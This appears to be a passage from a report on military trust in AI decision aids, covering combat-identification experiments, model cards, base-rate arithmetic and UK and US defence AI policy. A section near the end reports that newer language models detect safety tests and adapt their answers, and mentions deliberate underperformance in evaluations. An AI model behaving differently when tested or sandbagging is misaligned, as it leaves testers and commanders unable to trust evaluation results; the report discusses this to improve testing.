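Pokorny also followed 45 people for 12 weeks. Trust grew fastest among those who saw counterfactuals, and Pokorny describes trust as progressing from calibration to stabilisation to "mature trust". But if the participants trusted the model too much at the start, the counterfactual group would have had the worst result.

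### What officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in a fictional war against a major power. The officers, most of them aged 36 to 55, belong to the group from which the US military draws its generals and admirals.

Lushenko used a conjoint survey, a method that market researchers developed to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians it killed. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the average rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, these were some of the effects:

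| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

None of the nine features was an explanation, so the survey can't show whether officers would value one as much as, say, greater precision.

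The officers' answers were fairly consistent. When Lushenko repeated a description at the end, 87 per cent of the ratings matched the earlier ones. But consistent answers about an imagined technology don't predict how someone will handle a particular recommendation. Trust scores predicted behaviour poorly in the West Point experiment, which varied what people were told about an algorithm's testing, not the explanations the algorithm gave.

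The survey also told officers how many civilians the technology had killed before asking whether they trusted it, whereas an operator has to decide before the strike, without that information. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and that some combinations of features may have seemed unrealistic. The scenario described a technology that army forces use in battle, although Lushenko's main interest was AI that advises senior leaders on strategy. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards to both, but the survey did not test this.

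Average trust was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. One officer wrote, "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." Preferring a system because a person has the final say makes sense only if that person can catch the system's mistakes, and the survey did not test whether these officers could.

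## Does stating a system's reliability make soldiers rely on it better?

Stating how often a system is right is easier than explaining how it works, and the officers in Lushenko's survey trusted a more precise system more. Experiments suggest that stating a system's reliability mainly changes how readily people follow it. It does much less to help them tell which answers are wrong, although information that changes with the situation has sometimes helped.

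### Why "unknown" is ambiguous

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, and the US Army later developed devices that tell a soldier whether a distant figure is on the same side. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes one for infantry. The soldier points the rifle at the figure and sends a coded laser signal. If the figure is wearing a working transponder, the transponder returns a radio signal and the device reports "friend". If the device receives no valid return signal, it reports "unknown".

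An enemy produces an "unknown", but so does a civilian, an ally whose army uses different equipment, or a friend with a flat battery. The device can therefore confirm a friend but never an enemy. If soldiers check everyone in the area once, the share of "unknown" replies that come from enemies is

E / (E + C + (1 − r) × F)

Here E, C and F are the numbers of enemies, civilians and friends, and r is the share of friends that the device recognises. In these examples, r is 60 per cent. With ten enemies, five friends and no civilians, 83 per cent of the "unknown" figures are enemies. Adding five civilians lowers that to 59 per cent. With five enemies, ten friends and no civilians, the share of enemies is 56 per cent.

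A soldier told only that the device is "60 per cent reliable" can't work out any of these numbers without knowing who else is in the area. The reliability also depends on who is there. An earlier estimate put the hardware's reliability at nearly 99 per cent, but if a third of the friendly troops nearby are allies without transponders, the device will recognise only about two friends in three.

### Live fire with a device that misses friends

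Kogler had 12 military police fire live ammunition at pop-up targets between 75 and 200 metres away. Each run presented ten enemy targets and five friendly ones, which had a different camouflage pattern, for three to four seconds each. The shooters wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light. They had either no device, a simulated device that recognised all the friendly targets, or one that recognised three of the five, and they were told which before each run.

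| | No device | Recognises 60% of friends | Recognises all friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends shot at, clear goggles (of 60) | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Friends shot at, dark goggles (of 60) | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Friends shot at, darkest goggles (of 60) | 41 | 17 | 0 |
| Enemies not shot at, all goggles (of 360) | 48 | 44 | 32 |

Even the weaker device cut the number of friends shot at from 83 to 38 out of 180, and neither device made shooters miss significantly more enemies. Checking a target with a device took 1.9 seconds on average, but this didn't delay the first shot because shooters then decided faster. They first fired after 3.3 seconds on average with a device and 3.4 seconds without one.

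The weaker device probably did not protect friends it failed to recognise. In each run it reported exactly two friends as "unknown", and no shooter using it fired at more than two friends in a run. If shooters never fired at a target the device identified as a friend, as they never did with the perfect device, then they fired at 38 of the 72 unrecognised friends, or 53 per cent. With no device, they fired at 46 per cent of all friends. The difference may be due to chance, but a soldier whose own device has a flat battery gains little from a comrade's device.

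The shooters knew that the weaker device would miss two friends in five. Afterwards, they put their reliance on their own eyes at about 40 per cent with the weaker device and 30 per cent with the perfect one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The darkness of the goggles mattered more. With the darkest pair, shooters relied mostly on the device because they could hardly see the camouflage, and they couldn't work out from its reliability which "unknown" was a friend. Kogler always told the shooters the device's reliability, so the experiment can't show whether telling them made any difference.

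### Telling some users and not others

People may over-rely on an aid even when it is often wrong. In an experiment reported in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001), 91 students looked for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain, some of them with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, at rates of 0.27 and 0.13, whatever the aid's reliability.

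"60 per cent" meant different things in the Dzindolet and Kogler studies. Dzindolet's weakest aid was wrong on about four slides in ten, while Kogler's weaker device gave a misleading reply for only two targets in 15, because it never called an enemy a friend. A soldier who moved from one aid to the other and was told the same figure would badly misjudge one of them.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested disclosure directly in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). In a simulated shooting task, 24 people used an aid whose reliability varied, and the researchers told only half of them how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately to the aid's reliability. This is the best evidence that stating an overall reliability figure can help. But soldiers can make this adjustment without being able to tell which "unknown" targets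 are friends. If they hold fire on more of those targets, they will spare more friends but also let more enemies go.

A soldier may also forget a reliability figure given in a briefing, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) put the reliability information in the aid's display and compared several formats. Participants could use this information to adjust their reliance on the aid, and the format affected how well they did so.

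Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes Canadian military research in which soldiers learned beforehand how reliable an automatic target detector was and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. Hollands told the magazine that people who knew of the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. The article takes this to mean that informed soldiers shoot better, but it could equally mean that they shoot worse. If a detector tends to mistake civilians for soldiers, people who know this should be more sceptical when it reports a soldier, and following its bias would do harm. Hollands also said that people detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

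### A warning that people could not use

A warning about a specific fault made no difference in Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). Participants played an infantry soldier in a simulation. In the first experiment, 24 people used either a rifle-mounted identifier or a hand-held map of friendly positions. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends than without one.

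In the second experiment, another 24 people used the map, but in some runs it showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. The delay made participants shoot more friendly soldiers, whether or not the researchers had warned them about it, but had no significant effect on how many enemies they shot. Participants showed a strong tendency to shoot both with and without the warning.

The warning may have failed because it left out how to allow for the delay. A soldier walking at a normal pace covers about 15 metres in ten seconds, so someone standing well away from every marker on the map could still be a friend. Participants who knew about the delay still didn't know which way the friend had gone. An instruction such as "hold fire on anyone within 15 metres of a marker" might have worked better. Some participants may also have noticed the delay by themselves, since everyone did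 both the warned and the unwarned runs.

Caution without better information can do harm. In Bryant and Smith's *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (2009), participants played a similar game in which uniforms, equipment or behaviour sometimes became less reliable for telling friends from enemies. Participants became much less ready to shoot when friends were harder to recognise, but no better or worse at telling the two apart. The uncertainty changed how many enemies they shot but had no significant effect on how many friends they shot.

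### "Extensively tested" or "still undergoing testing"

Soldiers may be told only that a system has been tested, without a figure for its reliability. Kahn and colleagues studied the effect of such assurances in their aircraft experiment with West Point cadets and civilians. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft by their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, except in one of the nine experimental conditions, which had no advice. The source had either undergone "extensive testing and training" for the task or was still going through it.

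| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, source extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, advice from human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, but describing it as a machine or a person made little difference. Neither description had a clear effect on the civilians. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14 and 23 per cent for the two groups, about twice as high as its other figures, so the contrast between the groups is more dependable than the exact rates.

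Kahn and colleagues varied the description of the source independently of whether its advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" source was right only about half the time, just like the other one. Cadets who listened more to the tested source therefore gained nothing by it. The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, meaning greater trust in a source that has earned it, but the tested source had not earned any extra trust in this experiment.

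The result shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing. This habit is useful when the claims are true, but a supplier could exploit it by making false ones. The habit is not limited to soldiers. The civilians in this comparison were the respondents aged 25 or younger with some university education from a survey of 9,000 adults. In the full survey, people did change their answers more often when the source was extensively tested.

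### How often did people really follow wrong advice?

The paper gives a second pair of figures for following wrong advice, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These are about twice the table's figures, mainly because the denominators differ. The table's 3.9 per cent for cadets is 20 out of 516 rounds, and its 9.0 per cent for civilians is 143 out of 1,592. Those totals are about the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. For the cadets, 236 people × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 of the conditions gives about 524.

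But the advice was wrong in only about half the rounds, so people could follow wrong advice only in those. Halving the totals gives 20 out of 258, or 7.8 per cent, and 143 out of 796, or 18.0 per cent. The paper's second pair is close to these rates because it comes from a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

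The second pair is more useful to a commander, who wants to know what operators do when the system is wrong. But it probably understates how often wrong advice went uncorrected, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI would not be counted.

The figures for rejecting right advice need the same correction, and the result is implausible. If half the rounds contained right advice, the cadets rejected it in 229 of about 258 rounds (89 per cent), and the civilians in 90 per cent of theirs. The count most likely includes everyone who kept their first answer, even when that answer was right and the AI agreed with it. Cadets classified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so this would have happened often. If so, the nearly equal rates of 44 and 45 per cent are poor evidence for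 the researchers' conclusions that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms and that people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice.

### Were the cadets better because of their training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, though they say they can't prove it. Skill at the task is another possible reason. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

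The cadets also chose to take part. The course director invited 529, and 236 completed the survey in return for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course points. Those who did may have been the more conscientious cadets, or the ones most interested in AI.

The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is a good argument about skill but a weaker one about willingness to follow an AI, since many people first used a chatbot during those three years. The researchers attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to this period. The groups also differed in nationality and sex. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. A better test of training would randomly assign some cadets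 to a course on AI and then give all of them the same task.

### Confidence that changes from moment to moment

An overall reliability figure gives an operator the same reason to trust every answer. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others had a graph of its current confidence, updated during the flight. The pilots with the graph had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

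The pilots were also less prone to automation bias, according to Tatasciore and colleagues. But those who rejected all low-confidence advice also rejected the advice in that group that was correct. They had learned a rule for using the graph rather than judging each piece of advice on its merits.

Results from other tasks are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which an alarm with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than one with only two levels. But they also cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an aid to judge whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots. People used the aid no better when it displayed a confidence estimate, whether as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. Confidence labels did not help overall in the search-vehicle task either.

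In that task, even the doubtful advice was worth taking. The same kind of display could be more useful to a commander who must be 90 per cent sure before a strike, because a fall in confidence from 95 to 80 per cent would be a reason to stop and check.

### Showing people a model's weakness

Developers can also demonstrate a model's limitations before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 British adults, who judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants saw a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

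The introduction came in five versions. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth added a demonstration that a slight rotation, blur or change of brightness could greatly alter the prediction for the same lesion. A check afterwards confirmed that participants had understood the demonstration. But it had no effect on their trust in the system as a whole once the researchers controlled for existing differences, such as a general tendency to trust AI. It had a small effect on their ratings of individual cases compared with the version without examples, and its effect on calibration was significant for only some performance measures.

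The set of cases a person happened to see seemed to matter far more than the introduction. It explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual cases and the model's measured performance, while the introduction explained another 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions were.

The calibration measure could produce this result even if nobody noticed how often the model was right. If everyone rated their trust in every prediction at 70 out of 100, people who saw a set in which the model was right 70 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, while people who saw a set in which it was right 50 per cent of the time would be off by 20 points. The set of cases explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves and the introduction another 5.4 per cent, so their influence was similar.

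Calibration did not visibly improve over the 15 cases, as would be expected when participants never learned which predictions were right. They also rated the predictions without having to act on them. The experiment is a fair test of whether a warning changes what lay people believe, but it is weaker evidence about trained operators who see the results of earlier decisions.

Like the warning about the delayed map, the warning about blurred images describes a real weakness without identifying which answers that weakness has affected. To use the blur warning, an operator would have to look at the image, recognise that it was blurred, and have a better option than accepting the prediction.

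### One figure, several figures or one for each case

None of these experiments compared an overall reliability figure, figures for each set of conditions and figures for each case on the same task. A hypothetical example shows what each could contribute. A system labels 100 vehicles as missile launchers, and 80 of the labels are correct. In clear weather 57 of 60 are correct, and in fog 23 of 40 are. The staff have time to double-check 40 labels, and double-checking a wrong label always reveals the mistake.

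If soldiers know only that the system is right 80 per cent of the time, they have no reason to check one label before another. If 20 of 100 labels are wrong, checking 40 at random would catch 8 of the mistakes on average. Soldiers who know the system's accuracy in clear weather and in fog can instead check the 40 labels from fog and catch 17.

Now suppose the system also marks half the foggy labels as doubtful, and 15 of those 20 are wrong. If the staff checked only the doubtful labels, they would catch 15 mistakes with half the work of checking every foggy label. They would miss two mistakes among the unmarked foggy labels and the three in clear weather.

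An overall reliability figure is most useful for decisions that apply to every case, such as whether to use the system at all or how cautious to be by default. The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports using it to set the default level of caution. With a device that identifies friendly troops, the soldier also needs to know roughly how many friendly troops and civilians are in the area.

Reliability figures for particular conditions help when operators can recognise those conditions and have an alternative to relying on the system. "Allied troops in this sector carry no transponders" is more useful to a soldier than "the device recognises 60 per cent of friends", because the soldier then knows where an "unknown" result is least informative and another check is most needed.

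A confidence figure for each case can help more than either, if it separates right answers from wrong ones and a low value gives people a reason to act differently. It can also do more harm. If fog makes the system wrong but leaves its confidence high, the staff will spend their time on labels that need less checking, and separate reliability figures for clear weather and fog would have helped them more.

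## What can a model card justify to a commander?

A model card is a short document that states a model's intended use, test results and known limits. A good card can support a commander's belief that the system performs well in conditions like the current ones. It gives only a starting estimate of whether a particular recommendation is right, and it can't show whether the staff would notice a mistake unless someone has tested the staff too.

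### From a two-page card to a safety report

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every model they release, much as makers of electronic components publish datasheets. Commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women, and people discovered these errors only after the systems were in use.

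The proposed card has nine parts: basic details (such as the version), intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. For a model that detects missile launchers, the intended use might be daytime video from one type of drone camera. A list of unsuitable uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys, might rule out thermal cameras. The factors are anything that could change the model's performance, including the environment and the instrument that took the picture. Mitchell and colleagues want results for each factor and for combinations of factors. The metrics include the decision threshold, such as the score of 0.5 above which the software draws a yellow box.

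Developers can leave a lot out of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may be unable to share its training data, and they don't expect it to reveal proprietary methods.

AI companies now publish much longer documents, often called system cards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards, monitoring after release and outside testing, with about ten pages on misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such tests help a company decide whether a model is safe to release. They don't show how often the model would misread an intelligence report about a launcher, so an army would have to test that itself.

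In British defence, a system card describes the whole system around a model. A target recommendation may depend on several cameras, models and databases, so a card for the detector alone covers only part of what could go wrong. A 2026 handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre, summarised by Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, recommends short model cards for each model's purpose, performance and limits, and system cards for the risks of the complete system. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, offers a system card template for AI bought from outside suppliers.

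### Which rules apply in December 2026

Britain's main rules for defence AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry called it the principal policy framework for AI in a 2025 report, and the 2026 handbook follows it. The directive relies heavily on the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. This table sorts some of its provisions by the belief they could support.

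| Belief | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs well in conditions like these | Test it across the approved conditions, in realistic edge cases and after updates, and monitor it in use | Report how much of the approved conditions the tests covered |
| This recommendation is right | | Provide measures of uncertainty that users can understand |
| The staff would notice a mistake | Involve users in testing | Have an expert check output that supports risky decisions, and identify other sources of information |

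The compulsory steps mostly concern the system's general performance. The ministry reasons that testing can establish the overall level of risk, although it may be impossible to explain how a neural network reached an individual decision. That is a sensible basis for deciding whether to field a system, but it is less help to a commander who has to decide about one truck.

Compliance is also incomplete. The directive's cover note calls the directive an "ideal end state" in many respects, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The note tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Each major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer to oversee responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

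American policy has moved towards speed. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Pentagon ordered its AI office to make the latest AI models available to the forces within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers in testing now count as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

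Tests that Congress requires therefore remain compulsory, but the board can waive others. The memorandum doesn't mention the Pentagon's guidebooks on testing AI or its Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary set of assessment tools released in 2023. It neither withdraws them nor requires their use, but it orders the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

The memorandum also directs the AI office to judge its efforts by how much people use the systems and how much the systems affect missions, but usage alone doesn't show whether people rely on them appropriately.

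Stanley (2026), a Pentagon official, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Operation Epic Fury was proving the power of AI in combat. Stanley considered it settled that the technology works and said the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users. Success in one campaign is some evidence that a system performs well in that campaign's conditions. A commander elsewhere would still need to know how often the system's recommendations were wrong and how local conditions differ from that campaign's.

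NATO has principles of responsible use, and according to JSP 936 it was still developing a certification standard in November 2024. An AI handbook from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, aims to help commanders make informed decisions about AI, but it is non-binding guidance.

### How a 95 per cent detector can be wrong in most of its alarms

Suppose a model card lists a launcher detector's sensitivity and specificity as 95 per cent each, meaning that it raises an alarm for 95 per cent of launchers and no alarm for 95 per cent of other objects. The developer tested the detector on pictures, half of which showed launchers. In the area where the army uses it, 2 objects in 100 are launchers.

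| | Test pictures | Area of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Launchers | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 475 | 19 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 28% |

The detector works exactly as well in both places. The area of operations just has far more harmless objects that can set off a false alarm. If p is the share of objects that are launchers, the share of alarms that are right is

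sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

For 95 per cent of its alarms in the area of operations to be right, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent, or about one false alarm per 1,000 harmless objects instead of 50.

Developers are right to put so many launchers in the test, because with only 20 they could barely estimate the sensitivity. But a card that reports only "95 per cent accuracy" may lead readers to assume that 95 per cent of alarms are right. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is much more useful, because the staff can then redo the calculation for their own area.

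To judge how likely an alarm is to be right, commanders need an estimate of how common launchers are. No developer can supply this, so the intelligence staff have to. If 5 objects in 100 are launchers, half the alarms are right, but if only 1 in 100 is, 16 per cent are. The same card can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on the estimate.

A card can help with a particular recommendation in the same way. Before anyone looks more closely at the truck, the chance that it is a launcher is about 28 per cent, or odds of 19 to 49. Suppose an analyst then sees a raised tube, which is visible ten times as often in correct alarms as in false ones. The odds become 190 to 49, or a chance of about 80 per cent. A commander who had started from the card's 95 per cent would now be more than 99 per cent sure.

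The calculation treats the truck as a typical alarm. If the analyst also knows that a drilling company works nearby, the tube is weaker evidence, but the card would not show that.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Another supplier might report that its system had no failures in 300 trials. If the trials are independent and the system fails with probability p in each, the chance of a clean record is

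(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 4.9 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and a system with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. Statisticians therefore say that 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

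Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends partly on the volume of work. At the Maven Smart System's reported 5,000 targets a day, it would mean 50 failures a day.

The 300 pictures may also provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would. If they came from ten flights, and the light and dust on each flight determined whether the detector worked, they would amount to about ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

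Breaking results down by condition, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, leaves fewer trials behind each result. With three kinds of terrain and two cameras, 300 trials divided evenly give 50 for each combination. Even if all 50 succeed, they rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. The breakdown is still useful because it shows which conditions have little evidence. A single total could hide that 290 of the 300 trials took place in the desert.

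A clean test record is weak evidence of reliability if engineers fixed each failure and then repeated the same trials. JSP 936 guards against this by requiring separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification. A commander who reads "no failures" on a model card should check who ran the trials and whether the developers had already seen the test images.

### When the terrain, sensor, enemy or software changes

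All these figures apply only if field conditions resemble test conditions. No number of extra trials in Afghanistan would have revealed how badly the earlier models did in the Philippines. If a card names the terrain where the developer tested the model, a commander can at least see that conditions have changed.

A new camera can do similar damage even when the terrain stays the same, because a network may depend on image details that people don't notice. JSP 936 recommends training data from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the final system. If the test equipment differs from the operational equipment, the team must analyse and address the differences.

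Enemy deception is harder to document, because an enemy can learn which conditions make the system fail and then create them. Suppose the 1,000 objects include 40 inflatable decoys as well as the 20 launchers, and the detector gives an alarm for 90 per cent of the decoys. It still finds 19 launchers, but it also gives 36 alarms for decoys and 47 for other objects, so only 19 per cent of its alarms are right.

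Deception also undermines the argument from 300 clean trials. A failure rate of 1 per cent is an average over the objects in the test. If the failures all come from one paint pattern, an enemy who discovers it can paint every launcher that way, and the detector may miss them all. A card could list the deceptions testers tried and the results, but it can't include a probability for one that nobody has thought of.

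Software updates are easier to handle, since the army or its supplier knows when they happen. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new abilities after an update, because a model can lose one skill while it learns another. If the tests had to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, a team with 30 days to field a new model would have to run about 100 trials a day without a failure, and start again with the next version.

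A model card is most likely to help a commander if it describes the approved conditions in terms the staff can recognise, and if someone is responsible for noticing when those conditions no longer hold. Staff can recognise a limit such as "not tested in snow", but probably not one they would have to infer from a technical description of the training data.

### Language models that guess

The staff also need to know how often a language model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 4 per cent for Google's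 Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

The share of answers that are wrong also depends on how many of the questions the model can answer correctly, just as the share of correct alarms depends on how many objects are launchers. These rates therefore don't mean that 59 or 4 per cent of the answers are wrong. The table compares two models with these rates, assuming that both can answer the same number of questions correctly.

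| Questions the model knows (of 100) | Share of answers that are right, guessing rate of 59% | Share of answers that are right, guessing rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 96% |
| 20 | 30% | 86% |

The models differ in accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered more correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. A staff officer who will check every answer might reasonably prefer the more accurate model, but one who has no time to check has a strong reason to prefer the model that abstains when it lacks the answer.

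Military questions may also be much harder than the ones in the test. A model can't answer where a launcher moved last night from general knowledge, and if the reports it can search don't contain the answer, it has to guess or decline. The bottom row of the table may then be a better estimate of performance on military questions than the top row. A document for commanders would need results on questions like theirs, with separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

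These results also show how quickly a card can go out of date. GPT-6 Astra guessed on 50 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer. Its successor scored five points higher on the firm's overall index but guessed on 59 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, up from 48 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, but the guessing rate rose from 4 to 11 per cent. A headquarters that installed either new model but kept the old card would have a model that was better in most respects but guessed more often than the card indicated.

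### Language models that suspect a test

OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may then give the answers the testers expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models.

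Any document based on tests is less reliable if the model behaves differently when tested. The calculation for 300 clean trials assumes that the model fails as often in the field as in a trial. If it behaves more carefully when its inputs look like a test, the trials put an upper bound only on its failure rate in those conditions. Its failure rate in a headquarters could be much higher, however many more trials of the same kind are run.

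A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, and some results are more vulnerable to this suspicion than others. If a model lacks the information to locate a launcher, suspecting a test won't help it find the right answer. But it might be more likely to admit that it doesn't have the answer, or to stop when an instruction forbids the next step, and a commander would like to rely on both habits. A model might also do worse on purpose, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. An ordinary object detector doesn't raise this worry because it only assigns labels to pictures.

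Testers can make the trials more realistic, for instance by checking that their documents and software tools don't contradict one another. They can also compare the test results with a sample of the model's real work. A card would be more informative if it stated how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether it behaved differently in those cases.

### Would the staff notice a mistake?

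A detector's model card contains no evidence about how well people review its alarms. Their performance matters a great deal when most alarms are false. In the example with 19 correct and 49 false alarms, suppose the staff accept 91 per cent of the correct ones and reject 73 per cent of the false ones, as the students in the search-vehicle experiment did with the detailed display. They would pass on about 17 launchers and 13 harmless objects. Military staff could do much better or worse than the students, who had a different task, and the developer's test results can't be used to predict which.

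A system card could include this information if someone ran the test. The testers would mix recommendations they knew were wrong into the staff's normal work and count how many the staff rejected. They would need to plant many errors to reach a firm conclusion. A team that caught all 20 planted errors might still miss up to 14 per cent of such errors, by the same calculation as for the 300 trials.

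People may also be more careful when they know they are in a trial, the same problem testers have with language models. The result would apply only to similar working conditions. Testing a rested team on 20 labels in a morning doesn't show how a night shift would handle several hundred, so the card would have to state the workload and the time per decision along with the score. JSP 936 already calls for training that covers a wide variety of scenarios, including ones that strain the staff and the system, and those exercises would be a good place to collect the figures.

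### Do people read and use model cards?

There is some evidence that model cards influence which models people choose. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. But the people who download models are usually developers choosing a component, and that decision is very different from deciding whether to believe a yellow box on an operator's screen.

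*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that the cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. A military operator belongs to neither group. Mitchell and colleagues did include organisations deciding whether to adopt a model among the intended readers, and JSP 936 similarly requires the person who owns the risk to obtain the relevant information before reusing a model. The most likely reader of a military model card is therefore someone who approves the system months before an operator sees its output.

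An exercise could test whether cards help the operators themselves. Only half the teams would receive the card. Partway through, the video would change from desert to snow, which the card lists as untested. If the card works, teams with it should check more labels after the change and reject more wrong ones, without rejecting many more correct ones. A quiz about the card would be a poor substitute, because people can understand a warning without changing how much they trust the system, as they did in the skin-lesion experiment.

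## Could an explanation have prevented known friendly-fire and civilian deaths?

An explanation probably would not have prevented the deaths in most of the well-documented cases. The mistake usually lay in information that the system lacked or that people misread, and explaining the system's reasoning would not have revealed it. An explanation might have helped where a classification rested on weak evidence, such as a missing radio reply or an old database entry, because a display could have pointed out the weakness. Nobody has rerun these events with an explanation on the screen, so every judgement below about its effect is an inference.

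### Friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent. The share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed few Americans. Most of the 35 died because tank crews, gunners or pilots misjudged what they saw through their own sights, without a computer's recommendation. The 2003 shoot-downs are more relevant because a computer had classified the target.

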